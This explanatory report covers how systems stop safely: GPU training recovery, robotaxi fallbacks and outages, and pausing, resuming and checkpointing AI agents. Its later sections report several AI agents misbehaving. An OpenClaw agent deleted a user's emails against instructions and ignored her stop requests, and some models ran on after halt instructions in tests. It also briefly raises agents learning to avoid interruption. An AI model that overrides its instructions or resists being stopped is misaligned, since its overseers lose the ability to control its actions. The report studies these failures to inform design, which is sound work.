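Leto puts the memory that holds the weights under the control of a separate program that keeps running if the training program crashes. A "shadow" copy of the training program waits on the same machine with its network connections already prepared, and after a crash it takes over the weights where they are. Because a crash mid-update could leave only some weights changed, Leto updates them in small chunks and keeps the old version of the current chunk until that chunk is finished. The shadow can then undo the half-finished chunk and continue from there.

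On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, at least 3.6 times faster than the best system that relied on checkpoints. Its value on a real cluster depends on how often the hardware still works after a failure. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and another in which restarting the programs resolved 73 per cent.

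They also simulated a cluster of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes. If the hardware survived every failure, more than 95 per cent of the time was productive with Leto, about 10 percentage points more than with the competing system. If it survived half of them, the gain was around 4 points. If it never survived, Leto did slightly worse, because protecting the weights takes a little time at every step.

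Reusing a chip is a mistake if it has a numerical fault like those in Meta's seven bad machines. A quick check that the hardware responds would probably miss such a fault. For chips that need replacing, Xie and colleagues keep spare machines ready and copy the training state needed for recovery into a neighbouring machine's memory at every step. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, a spare took over in about 40 seconds while the other machines waited.

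### Which designs halt

Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, tested eight training set-ups with no recovery mechanism on a cluster of eight GPUs, killing one worker program in each. Six set-ups halted, all of which needed a contribution from every worker at each step, either because the workers pooled their gradients or because each held a different part of the model.

The other two designs kept training. In one, a central server accepted whatever gradients arrived within five seconds. It lost about 14 per cent of its speed, as expected from losing one worker in seven. In the other, called gossip training, each worker had its own model and averaged it with its neighbours'. Gossip training was the only design that reliably survived several failures in quick succession.

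Gossip training was resilient but much slower. It processed 10.7 samples a second on each GPU before the fault, while a synchronous design that halted processed 285 on the same task. The synchronous design could be idle 96 per cent of the time and still process as much data. The gossip set-up also used slower communication software, so its design accounts for only part of the gap.

Much of the delay in the halted set-ups was avoidable. The remaining workers took about 10 minutes to detect the missing one because that is the default time limit in PyTorch, the software they used. When Aljbab and Barrak set the limit to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. However, a limit that is too short will treat slow workers as failed and cause needless restarts.

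At 32,000 chips, stopping the whole run is reasonable because it takes up 3 to 5 per cent of the time and the run resumes from a known state. At 100,000, Meta does better by suspending 8,192 chips so that about 90,000 can continue. The affected replica is fail-stop, which allows the run as a whole to be fail-degraded. This works because each replica can train without the others for a while, and a returning replica can copy everything it missed.

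## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

A driverless taxi can endanger people by stopping, because it may become an obstacle wherever it stops, whereas a suspended replica in Meta's cluster only wastes money while it waits for a new chip. In the halting rule p × L > C, the harm from stopping (C) may therefore include injuries. Between 2023 and 2026, taxis that were trying to stop safely, or had already stopped, dragged a pedestrian along a street, blocked a fire engine and left passengers in the middle lane of an elevated road.

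### Three places to stop

Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. New rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, define this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This definition is weaker than Stolte and colleagues' definition of a safe state because it doesn't limit the remaining risk. It also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car could meet it while blocking the exit of a fire station.

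A car can stop in its lane, at the kerb or at its depot, and these demand very different amounts of working equipment.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | brakes and enough steering to stay straight | other vehicles hit it or can't get past |
| At the kerb | also full steering, a view to the side and behind, and software that can find a free space | it hits someone on the way |
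| At the depot | almost everything, including enough battery and a passable road | the fault gets worse during the drive |

The depot is usually the best place for a faulty car to stop, but also the hardest to reach. Designers would like the car to choose the best stopping place it can reach with its remaining equipment. To do that, the software has to determine which equipment still works.

A system can shut down over a false alarm and lose its ability to stop safely. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the October 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for a wrong position on the map. The driving system shut itself down, which left the car without the equipment it needed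 for even the simplest stop, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a street sign. California now requires manufacturers to describe how a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if the driving system can no longer get it there.

### When the car should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise explained in a recall notice the following month that the software had misread the collision as a side impact and had tried to pull over.

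Pulling over caused further harm here because the software had not detected that a person was under the car. Pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane, but after a collision, even a small chance that someone is under the car justifies blocking the road for a few minutes. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

By then the DMV had withdrawn Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver, after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

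### Waiting for a person to answer

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs remote staff who respond when its cars request help. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives a car information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes it from a distance. Waymo's staff advise the car, which still drives itself.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

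About 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The Cyprus Mail put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. If each request takes a minute to answer, the staff can handle 70 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, about 42 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. But if 700 cars ask at the same moment, the last waits ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. A team large enough for ordinary days can therefore fail suddenly when many cars need help at once.

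Extra staff would have shortened the queue but could not have helped every car, because the mobile network also failed in places and cars lost contact with the company. Most pulled over and parked, but the city received 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Other drivers had to swerve round some of them. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). City officials had struggled to reach the company by other means.

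Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. It told cars to pull over where they could and brought them back to depots in waves, so they would not all join traffic at once. At 8:24 p.m. its chief executive told Lurie that every location he had reported was clear. Service resumed the next day.

To fix the problem, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that regulators were partly to blame because they had required a mobile connection, and that the cars could have pulled over without one. The California State Assembly's summary of the requirement says the link must report the car's position and status and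 let passengers talk to staff, which would not oblige a company to leave a car in a junction when the link fails.

### A hundred cars at once

Baidu ran hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, China, under the name Apollo Go. Around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, more than 100 of them stopped. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reported that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out.

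One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another passenger, interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey and could not reach customer service. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

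Suppose each of 500 taxis stops in a lane once every 1,000 hours and stays there for half an hour. An average of 0.25 taxis would then be stationary at any moment, and 100 independent breakdowns in the same evening would be practically impossible, so the taxis must have had a common-cause failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought they had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers and that their driving software was sound. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a communication fault or a weakness in the software had triggered a "safe stop" that was not designed for large-scale failures.

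One detail in Wang's account supports Zhu's explanation. The taxi left the main carriageway after the emergency call system responded, so it could evidently still steer and drive. If the other taxis were in the same condition, they were physically able to stop at the kerb but made the most basic kind of stop, in the lane.

No official finding has settled the matter. A city transport official promised in April that the investigation's results would be public. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In September, Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's partial return. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that a lost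 connection made the cars stop where they were, but gives no source.

Even so, the authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. They finished the review in late June and then resumed issuing permits. By August, people could hail Baidu's taxis in a few outlying districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest roads. Without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether the same fault could stop the fleet again.

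### Stopped cars run down

A stopped car still uses energy if its systems are on. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show in San Francisco filled the roads around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. Staff and firefighters needed several hours to clear them, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the jam.

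Suppose a car's computers, sensors and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts at a standstill. The car leaves for its depot when it has 5 kilowatt-hours left, and the drive takes 3. That leaves energy for one hour in a jam, which is plenty on most evenings but was not enough on this one. The warehouse robot had the same problem when its monitor assumed a dry floor. A car in a growing jam has to leave early, because at first it can't reach the depot, then it can't reach the kerb, and finally it can't move at all.

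Cars also stopped because the car in front had stopped. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that other Waymos queued behind a disabled one, in a line that stretched into the Presidio. Human drivers slowly realised that the cars weren't moving and drove round them. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had seen this before and said that when the first car in a line "doesn't know what to do", "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

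Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", and the roads would certainly have been jammed even without its cars. It said it was looking for ways to cope better with major disruptions, a much vaguer response than the software update that followed the blackout.

Even one stopped car can be dangerous. A single taxi blocked a fire engine in San Francisco, and a passenger in the middle lane in Wuhan would have been in danger even if every other taxi had kept running. When many cars stop at once, there are also fewer crews available for each car and fewer ways around the blockage. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to move a car, one stopped car can be cleared in 20 minutes, but 100 would take more than three hours, and the crews may be stuck in the same traffic.

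### New rules for fallbacks and remote staff

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to report each case in which a driverless car stops in a live lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Until then, the DMV had learned of cars stranded in traffic only from social media and the news. Companies must report how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Regulators should therefore be able to tell ordinary breakdowns from failures of a whole fleet.

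A company also has to explain when its cars call for remote help and how quickly staff respond, and give the average and longest connection delays. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that remote staff must meet licensing and training standards. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The Robot Report explains that if officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. That would help only with cars that are still connected.

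According to 数智研究社, a version of the Chinese draft standard completed on 16 June 2026 requires a car to handle the situation safely with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This is a better principle than enlarging the remote team, because it removes the cars' shared dependence on remote help.

However, a car that requests confirmation less often will act on more of its own errors, because people have fewer chances to catch them. Designers could keep the requests and change what happens when no one answers. After 20 seconds, for example, the car could clear the junction and park, which needs less judgement than finishing the trip.

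### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to company data, Waymo's cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a similar case in November 2026, when he put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). The blackout and the Fourth of July jam caused no reported injuries among Waymo's passengers, so they do little to weaken its case.

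But crash statistics leave out delays to fire engines. They also come mostly from ordinary days, when faults affect one car at a time and staff have time to respond. According to a CNN investigation that Maxwell summarises, the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but they also disrupt emergency services.

Philip Koopman, who specialises in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Cyprus Mail that regulators should make the companies prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile links, block roads and send out every ambulance in the city, all at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think a company should need further permits once its fleet passes a certain size.

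Their proposal follows from how these failures grow. A hundred cars that each pass every test may still share one network, one map and one team of 70 people, and testing a single car will not reveal this. A company could cut the connection to a large part of its fleet, on a closed site or in simulation, and count how many cars reach the kerb. The crash record and the critics' argument are compatible, since a fleet can prevent many injuries over a year and still be unprepared for a failure that affects many cars at once.

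### Pausing before anything breaks down

In May 2026, Waymo also deliberately suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The same month, it paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami after cars had driven into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over that fault.

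A planned pause avoids most of the dangers of an emergency stop. The company stops accepting new trips of the affected kind, so no car has to stop in traffic and get help from a remote assistant. During Waymo's freeway pause, its taxis continued to use ordinary streets, so the pause was fail-degraded for the service as a whole. The main drawbacks were longer journeys and lost business, especially trips to airports.

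A pause can shift risk elsewhere. If Waymo's cars have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, giving the same trips to human drivers would cause five times as many injury crashes. A company should therefore suspend only the part of the service that the fault affects. The limited pause was probably right, because any safety advantage may not extend to freeways with roadworks, where the cars had a known weakness.

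But it did not fix the fault. Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Unlike the cars in the blackout, these kept going when they should have stopped, and no request for confirmation appears to have held them back.

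On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department imposed the ban because corrections made after similar incidents in May had failed. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before.

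Waymo chose when to stop in May, but it must now show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars can return to California's freeways. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over immediately without a mobile connection.

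## Can an AI agent be paused mid-task and safely resumed?

Waymo could pause its freeway rides fairly easily because it only had to stop accepting new trips. A software agent is harder to pause because people usually want to stop it in the middle of a task.

A software agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request, such as to search an inbox or pay £840. An ordinary program, which Wang and colleagues call the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the text that the model reads, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished. Because only the harness acts on requests, people can try to stop an agent either by sending the model a message or by making the harness stop carrying out the model's requests.

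Suppose a company's agent has 40 supplier invoices to pay. It checks each invoice against the order, sends a payment request to the bank and records the payment in the company's ledger. A manager notices something odd about a later invoice and pauses the agent after it has sent the 23rd payment request but before it has recorded the payment. The ledger now shows 22 payments, but the bank may have made 23.

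This can easily happen. If each invoice takes 30 seconds, and 3 of those seconds pass between sending the payment and recording it, one pause in ten will fall in that gap. If the agent then pays an £840 invoice twice, this adds an average of £84 per pause to C, the cost of a pause in the halting rule.

A pause from which the agent can safely resume has to do four things:

- stop the agent from starting new actions;
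- deal with actions already under way;
- save the state of the work;
- check, before work resumes, that the world still matches what the agent saved.

### Asking the model to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. It carried on until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

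Yue's explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, is that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses an agent's older text to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process. That would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored her later messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. The agent told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

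According to Tom's Hardware, other users told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". If they are right, sending only that word would have stopped the agent, even though her full sentences did not, because the program would have acted on it without passing it to the model.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested stop messages more systematically. Agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, they were told to halt, either in extra text in the command's output or in a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.

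The channel affected only whether the two models' responses mentioned the halt. None did when it came in the command's output, but those in all 20 trials did when it came in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the halt came in the command's output.

These models are old and their task was harmless, so they may have given more weight to finishing it than to the halt instruction. That would explain the result without any motive to resist. Command output is also a poor place for a halt instruction, because a well-designed agent should be wary of instructions that appear in files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted them.

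Agents complied more often with requests not to start. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials when the server sent a withdrawal request as they connected.

### Stopping the agent from outside

Munirathinam also had the harness check each tool's output for the halt and end the loop as soon as it appeared. This stopped six models in all 120 trials. When the same models received the halt only as a request, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23 per cent. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28.

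The perfect score is unsurprising, because the model gets no further turn. It is mainly evidence that the code works with models from several companies. The score covers only actions that pass through the loop, so a program the agent had already started in the background would keep running.

An outside control can do more than end the loop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses between allowing an action and forbidding it: pausing, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the request, deferring it and rolling it back. The manager could narrow the invoice agent's permissions so that it keeps checking invoices but can't pay them, which would make it fail-degraded. Tallam has tested the component that makes these decisions, but not the whole design with a working agent.

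The harness also has to report that the agent has stopped. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such a system is not fail-stop, because a user would see an ordinary answer and have no reason to suspect that the agent had stopped.

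### Actions that slip past a pause

Most developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness with controls for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks. It replaced the language model with fixed programs, so any failure came from the framework.

| Control | What its name suggests | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | nothing happens until a person decides | in all five frameworks that have one, an action running alongside the request for approval went ahead |
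| Resume | the agent does not repeat finished work | both versions of LangGraph repeated an action, while LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's did not |
| Cancel | no action takes effect afterwards | in all six, some actions took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation |
| Time limit | no action takes effect after the deadline | both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework let late actions through, and CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

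By contrast, OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt, so developers at least learned that the limits would not work.

Failures of approval pauses are the most serious, because approval is meant to protect against actions that nobody can undo. A model can request several actions in one turn, and frameworks often run them at the same time. Suppose the agent asks to pay invoice 24, which needs the manager's approval, and to email the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework holds the payment but sends the email, so the manager may reject a payment that the supplier has already been told to expect.

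Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to see which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 694 that depended on the approval or came in a later step did. A manager could not stop the 577 by replying faster, because an action in the same step finishes before the framework lets anyone reply.

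When real models ran the tasks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o to none of 300 for a DeepSeek model. Khan had picked three tasks that tend to produce parallel requests, and an action went ahead every time a model made one, so the rate depends entirely on how often models make parallel requests. In a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. But when a task called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both in one turn in all 500 runs.

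Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action going ahead while the user was still deciding. Users might not notice when it happens.

Khan argues that a framework which runs actions in parallel, but pauses only the one awaiting approval, must either give up running consequential actions in parallel, let some of them escape, or send every action through a gate that does not depend on the framework's own schedule. Khan built such a gate, SoundGate, which holds each action until someone decides, refuses rejected actions, ignores repeats and blocks anything from a cancelled run. No action escaped when Khan added it to the same 1,200 runs, and it delayed each action by about a millisecond. The guarantee fails if any tool can reach the outside world without passing through the gate.

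A gate cannot recall the 23rd payment, which has already passed through it. Killing the process, like a category 0 stop in a robot, is certain to halt the work but may leave it in an awkward state. An orderly stop would block new payments at once, give the bank perhaps 30 seconds to reply about the 23rd, record the reply, save the state and then end the process.

### Did the bank make the 23rd payment?

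Sometimes no reply comes. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains why a better model cannot solve this problem. Let O(s) be what the agent observes when the world is in state s. If the bank made the payment but its reply got lost, the agent sees a timeout. If the request never arrived, the agent also sees a timeout, so

O(paid) = O(unpaid)

When the agent resumes, it should record the payment if it went through before the pause, and send it again if it did not. A capable model may guess well, but it cannot be certain, because it lacks the information to tell whether the payment went through.

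The tool can supply the missing information, for example by letting the agent check a payment's status with the bank. Alternatively, it can make the action safe to repeat. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking invoice 23 as paid is idempotent, but sending £840 is not. A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key for each payment. If a second request arrives with the key "invoice-23", the bank returns the result of the first and moves no money. The agent can then resend the request without knowing whether the first one went through.

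Agents complicate this standard method. Ordinary software repeats a request exactly, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes it again and may word it differently. If the software derives the key from the wording, "Inv. 23" and "Invoice 23 (June)" produce different keys and the bank pays twice. The harness should therefore derive the key from something that stays the same, such as the invoice number.

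If the bank does pay twice, the company needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It can ask the supplier to return £840. This doesn't fully undo the payment, since the money may take days to come back and the supplier may dispute the claim. Some actions can't really be offset, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, for which the best remedy may be an apology.

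An effect log is a lasting record, kept outside the agent's memory, of actions that affect the outside world. It helps the company find out what it has to put right. The harness writes "about to pay invoice 23" before it sends the request and adds the result when the bank replies. After the pause, the log has 22 complete entries, one with no result, and none for the remaining 17 invoices, so the harness needs to ask the bank only about invoice 23.

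Wang tested several such features on GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each comparison changed only the tools' interface and kept the task, model and injected fault the same. When the reply was lost after the action had taken effect, interfaces with safeguards such as idempotence cut the rate of duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points.

Two other features were each tested in 72 matched pairs, and the agent always recovered with the feature and never without it. One gave every call a lasting identity, so that the agent could resume an interrupted call instead of starting a new one. The other saved the call's progress outside the running process, so that it survived when the process lost its memory. An agent may need both, because a call's identity is useful only if a record of the call survives. Wang designed each test to trigger the problem that the feature solves, so the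 results show that the features work when needed, but not how often agents need them.

### Why a restored checkpoint can pay an invoice twice

Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint after the 22nd invoice and the company now restores it. The agent's memory lists invoice 23 as next, so the agent pays it. The checkpoint restores the agent's state exactly but doesn't roll back the bank's records, so if the agent had paid invoice 23 before the restore, it has now paid it twice.

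Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced this failure in LangGraph. Their workflow made a payment and fetched the receipt in a single step, and the framework saved its state only at the end of each step. When fetching the receipt failed, the framework went back to the last checkpoint, saved after a person had approved the payment but before the agent had made it, so the agent paid again under the same approval.

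If an agent records a payment before sending it, a pause between the two steps leaves an invoice that the ledger shows as paid but the bank never paid. Wu and colleagues tried both recording first and acting first in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They caused a failure between the two steps, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Recording first went wrong in 93 workflows, and acting first in 90.

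The order therefore determines only which mistake the agent makes. With invoices, missing a payment is usually better than paying twice, because the supplier will ask for the money. A safety warning, however, is better sent twice than not sent. Avoiding both mistakes requires idempotent actions, an effect log that the harness checks against the bank, or a transaction in which the action and its record either both take effect or both fail.

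Wu and colleagues looked for other problems after a rollback. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run.

| Problem after the rollback | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step gives a different result | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's own state | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | 28.2% |
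| The outside world has changed | 11.4% |
| An outside action has left no trace in the agent's memory | 2.3% |

The double payment belongs in the last row. Such errors are rare in the table because most tasks involved local files and databases, and few had lasting effects on outside services. An agent that mostly pays invoices would presumably face them far more often. The high figures at the top may overstate the harm, because Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did any damage.

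Restoring an agent's files and task history to different points in time can cause errors even when the task affects nothing outside the computer. For example, an agent might fix a faulty program, test it and note that the tests passed. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the note, the agent may release the faulty version as if it had passed. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files and the task history separately, which makes this mismatch easy to produce.

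Saving more of an agent's state prevents only some of the problems. E2B saves the memory and files of the agent's whole virtual computer together, and it never left out part of the agent's state or combined state from different moments. It still had the other three problems, because a snapshot of the agent's computer doesn't include outside systems such as the bank.

### What changed during the pause?

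The manager's pause lasts two hours, from 10:14 to 12:14. During the pause, a colleague pays invoice 35 by hand, and the supplier of invoice 31 confirms that its bank details have changed. The agent's saved state, which was correct when the pause began, is now wrong. Wu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems and found no general mechanism for rechecking such outside facts before an agent resumes.

In one case, an agent was about to set up email forwarding for a test mailbox when the system saved a checkpoint. The agent later selected a real mailbox to inspect it. After a rollback to the checkpoint, the agent repeated the forwarding request, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected and began to forward real messages. The agent had permission to set up forwarding only for the test mailbox.

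Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved states whose meaning depended on circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the invoice agent has noted that it should pay a foreign supplier "at the current rate", the amount may change during the pause. A note giving the date and the rate would still mean the same thing at 12:14.

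Attaching conditions to each payment is safer than having the harness recheck all 17 remaining invoices when the agent resumes, because a colleague might pay another one five minutes after the recheck. The conditions make the payment system refuse a payment unless the invoice is still unpaid, the account details still match and the approval is still valid. In Wang's tests, such conditions and related safeguards cut unsafe actions by 50 percentage points when data or permissions had changed.

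### When the user changes the request

The manager may also want the agent to resume with different instructions, such as leaving out any invoice above £5,000. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents adapt. The researchers rewrote 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map so that the agent could not reliably get the right answer without a later message. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. It arrived when the agent had taken about 60 per cent of the actions it would have taken uninterrupted.

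When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with 13 per cent when it never received the message. The other five models completed between about 22 and 44 per cent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and agents that had not adapted by then rarely did.

Many tasks still failed, but interruption may not be the main reason. Some of the tasks may just have been hard, since the comparison was with agents that never got the message, not with agents that had the full request from the start. The test was also easier than real life in one way, because no message invalidated work the agent had already done. If the manager rules out payments above £5,000 after the agent has paid invoice 12 for £7,000, the agent needs a compensating action as well as a new plan.

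The old plan may also keep producing output for a while. When a request changes, a harness usually cancels the old job on the server that runs the model and submits a new one. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA cancelled 18 jobs this way and still received 170 tokens from them, because the text was already queued for delivery. Those tokens could complete a request to make a payment that the manager has just ruled out.

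The RETIRE system numbers each version of the plan. When the request changes, the server first raises the number and then discards any output that carries the old one. It stops the remaining old work at the next safe point, keeps the calculations that both plans share, such as those for the text of the invoices, and starts the new plan. It frees the old plan's memory later so the new plan doesn't have to wait.

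In one test, the delay before the new plan's first token was about 1.13 seconds on an ordinary server, and RETIRE cut it by a median of 17 per cent. The benefit was much larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records, which included 24 changes of plan. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine plans made progress. RETIRE slows normal text generation by about 1 per cent.

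RETIRE controls only what leaves the model's server. The harness handles outside actions, so RETIRE does not undo a payment the agent already sent under the old plan.

### Repairing the agent before it resumes

People often pause an agent because it has made a mistake, and a perfect checkpoint may restore the mistake too. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and asked what would have rescued them. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

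Suppose invoice 31 looked odd because it was a reminder for an invoice the agent had already paid, and the agent treats every reminder as a new bill. Going back to the 22nd payment would not help, because the agent would reach invoice 31 again and pay it. The manager has to correct the instructions and check whether the agent has already paid any other reminders. The agent can then resume from the effect log, starting with the bank's answer about the 23rd payment.

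## How can a learning agent be kept from avoiding interruptions?

Pausing the invoice agent did not change how it would behave next time, because nobody trained it on the result. Other systems keep learning from their own experience, and if pauses reduce their reward, they may learn to avoid whatever leads people to pause them. This can happen without any wish to survive or any knowledge of an off switch.

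### A robot that learns to stay indoors

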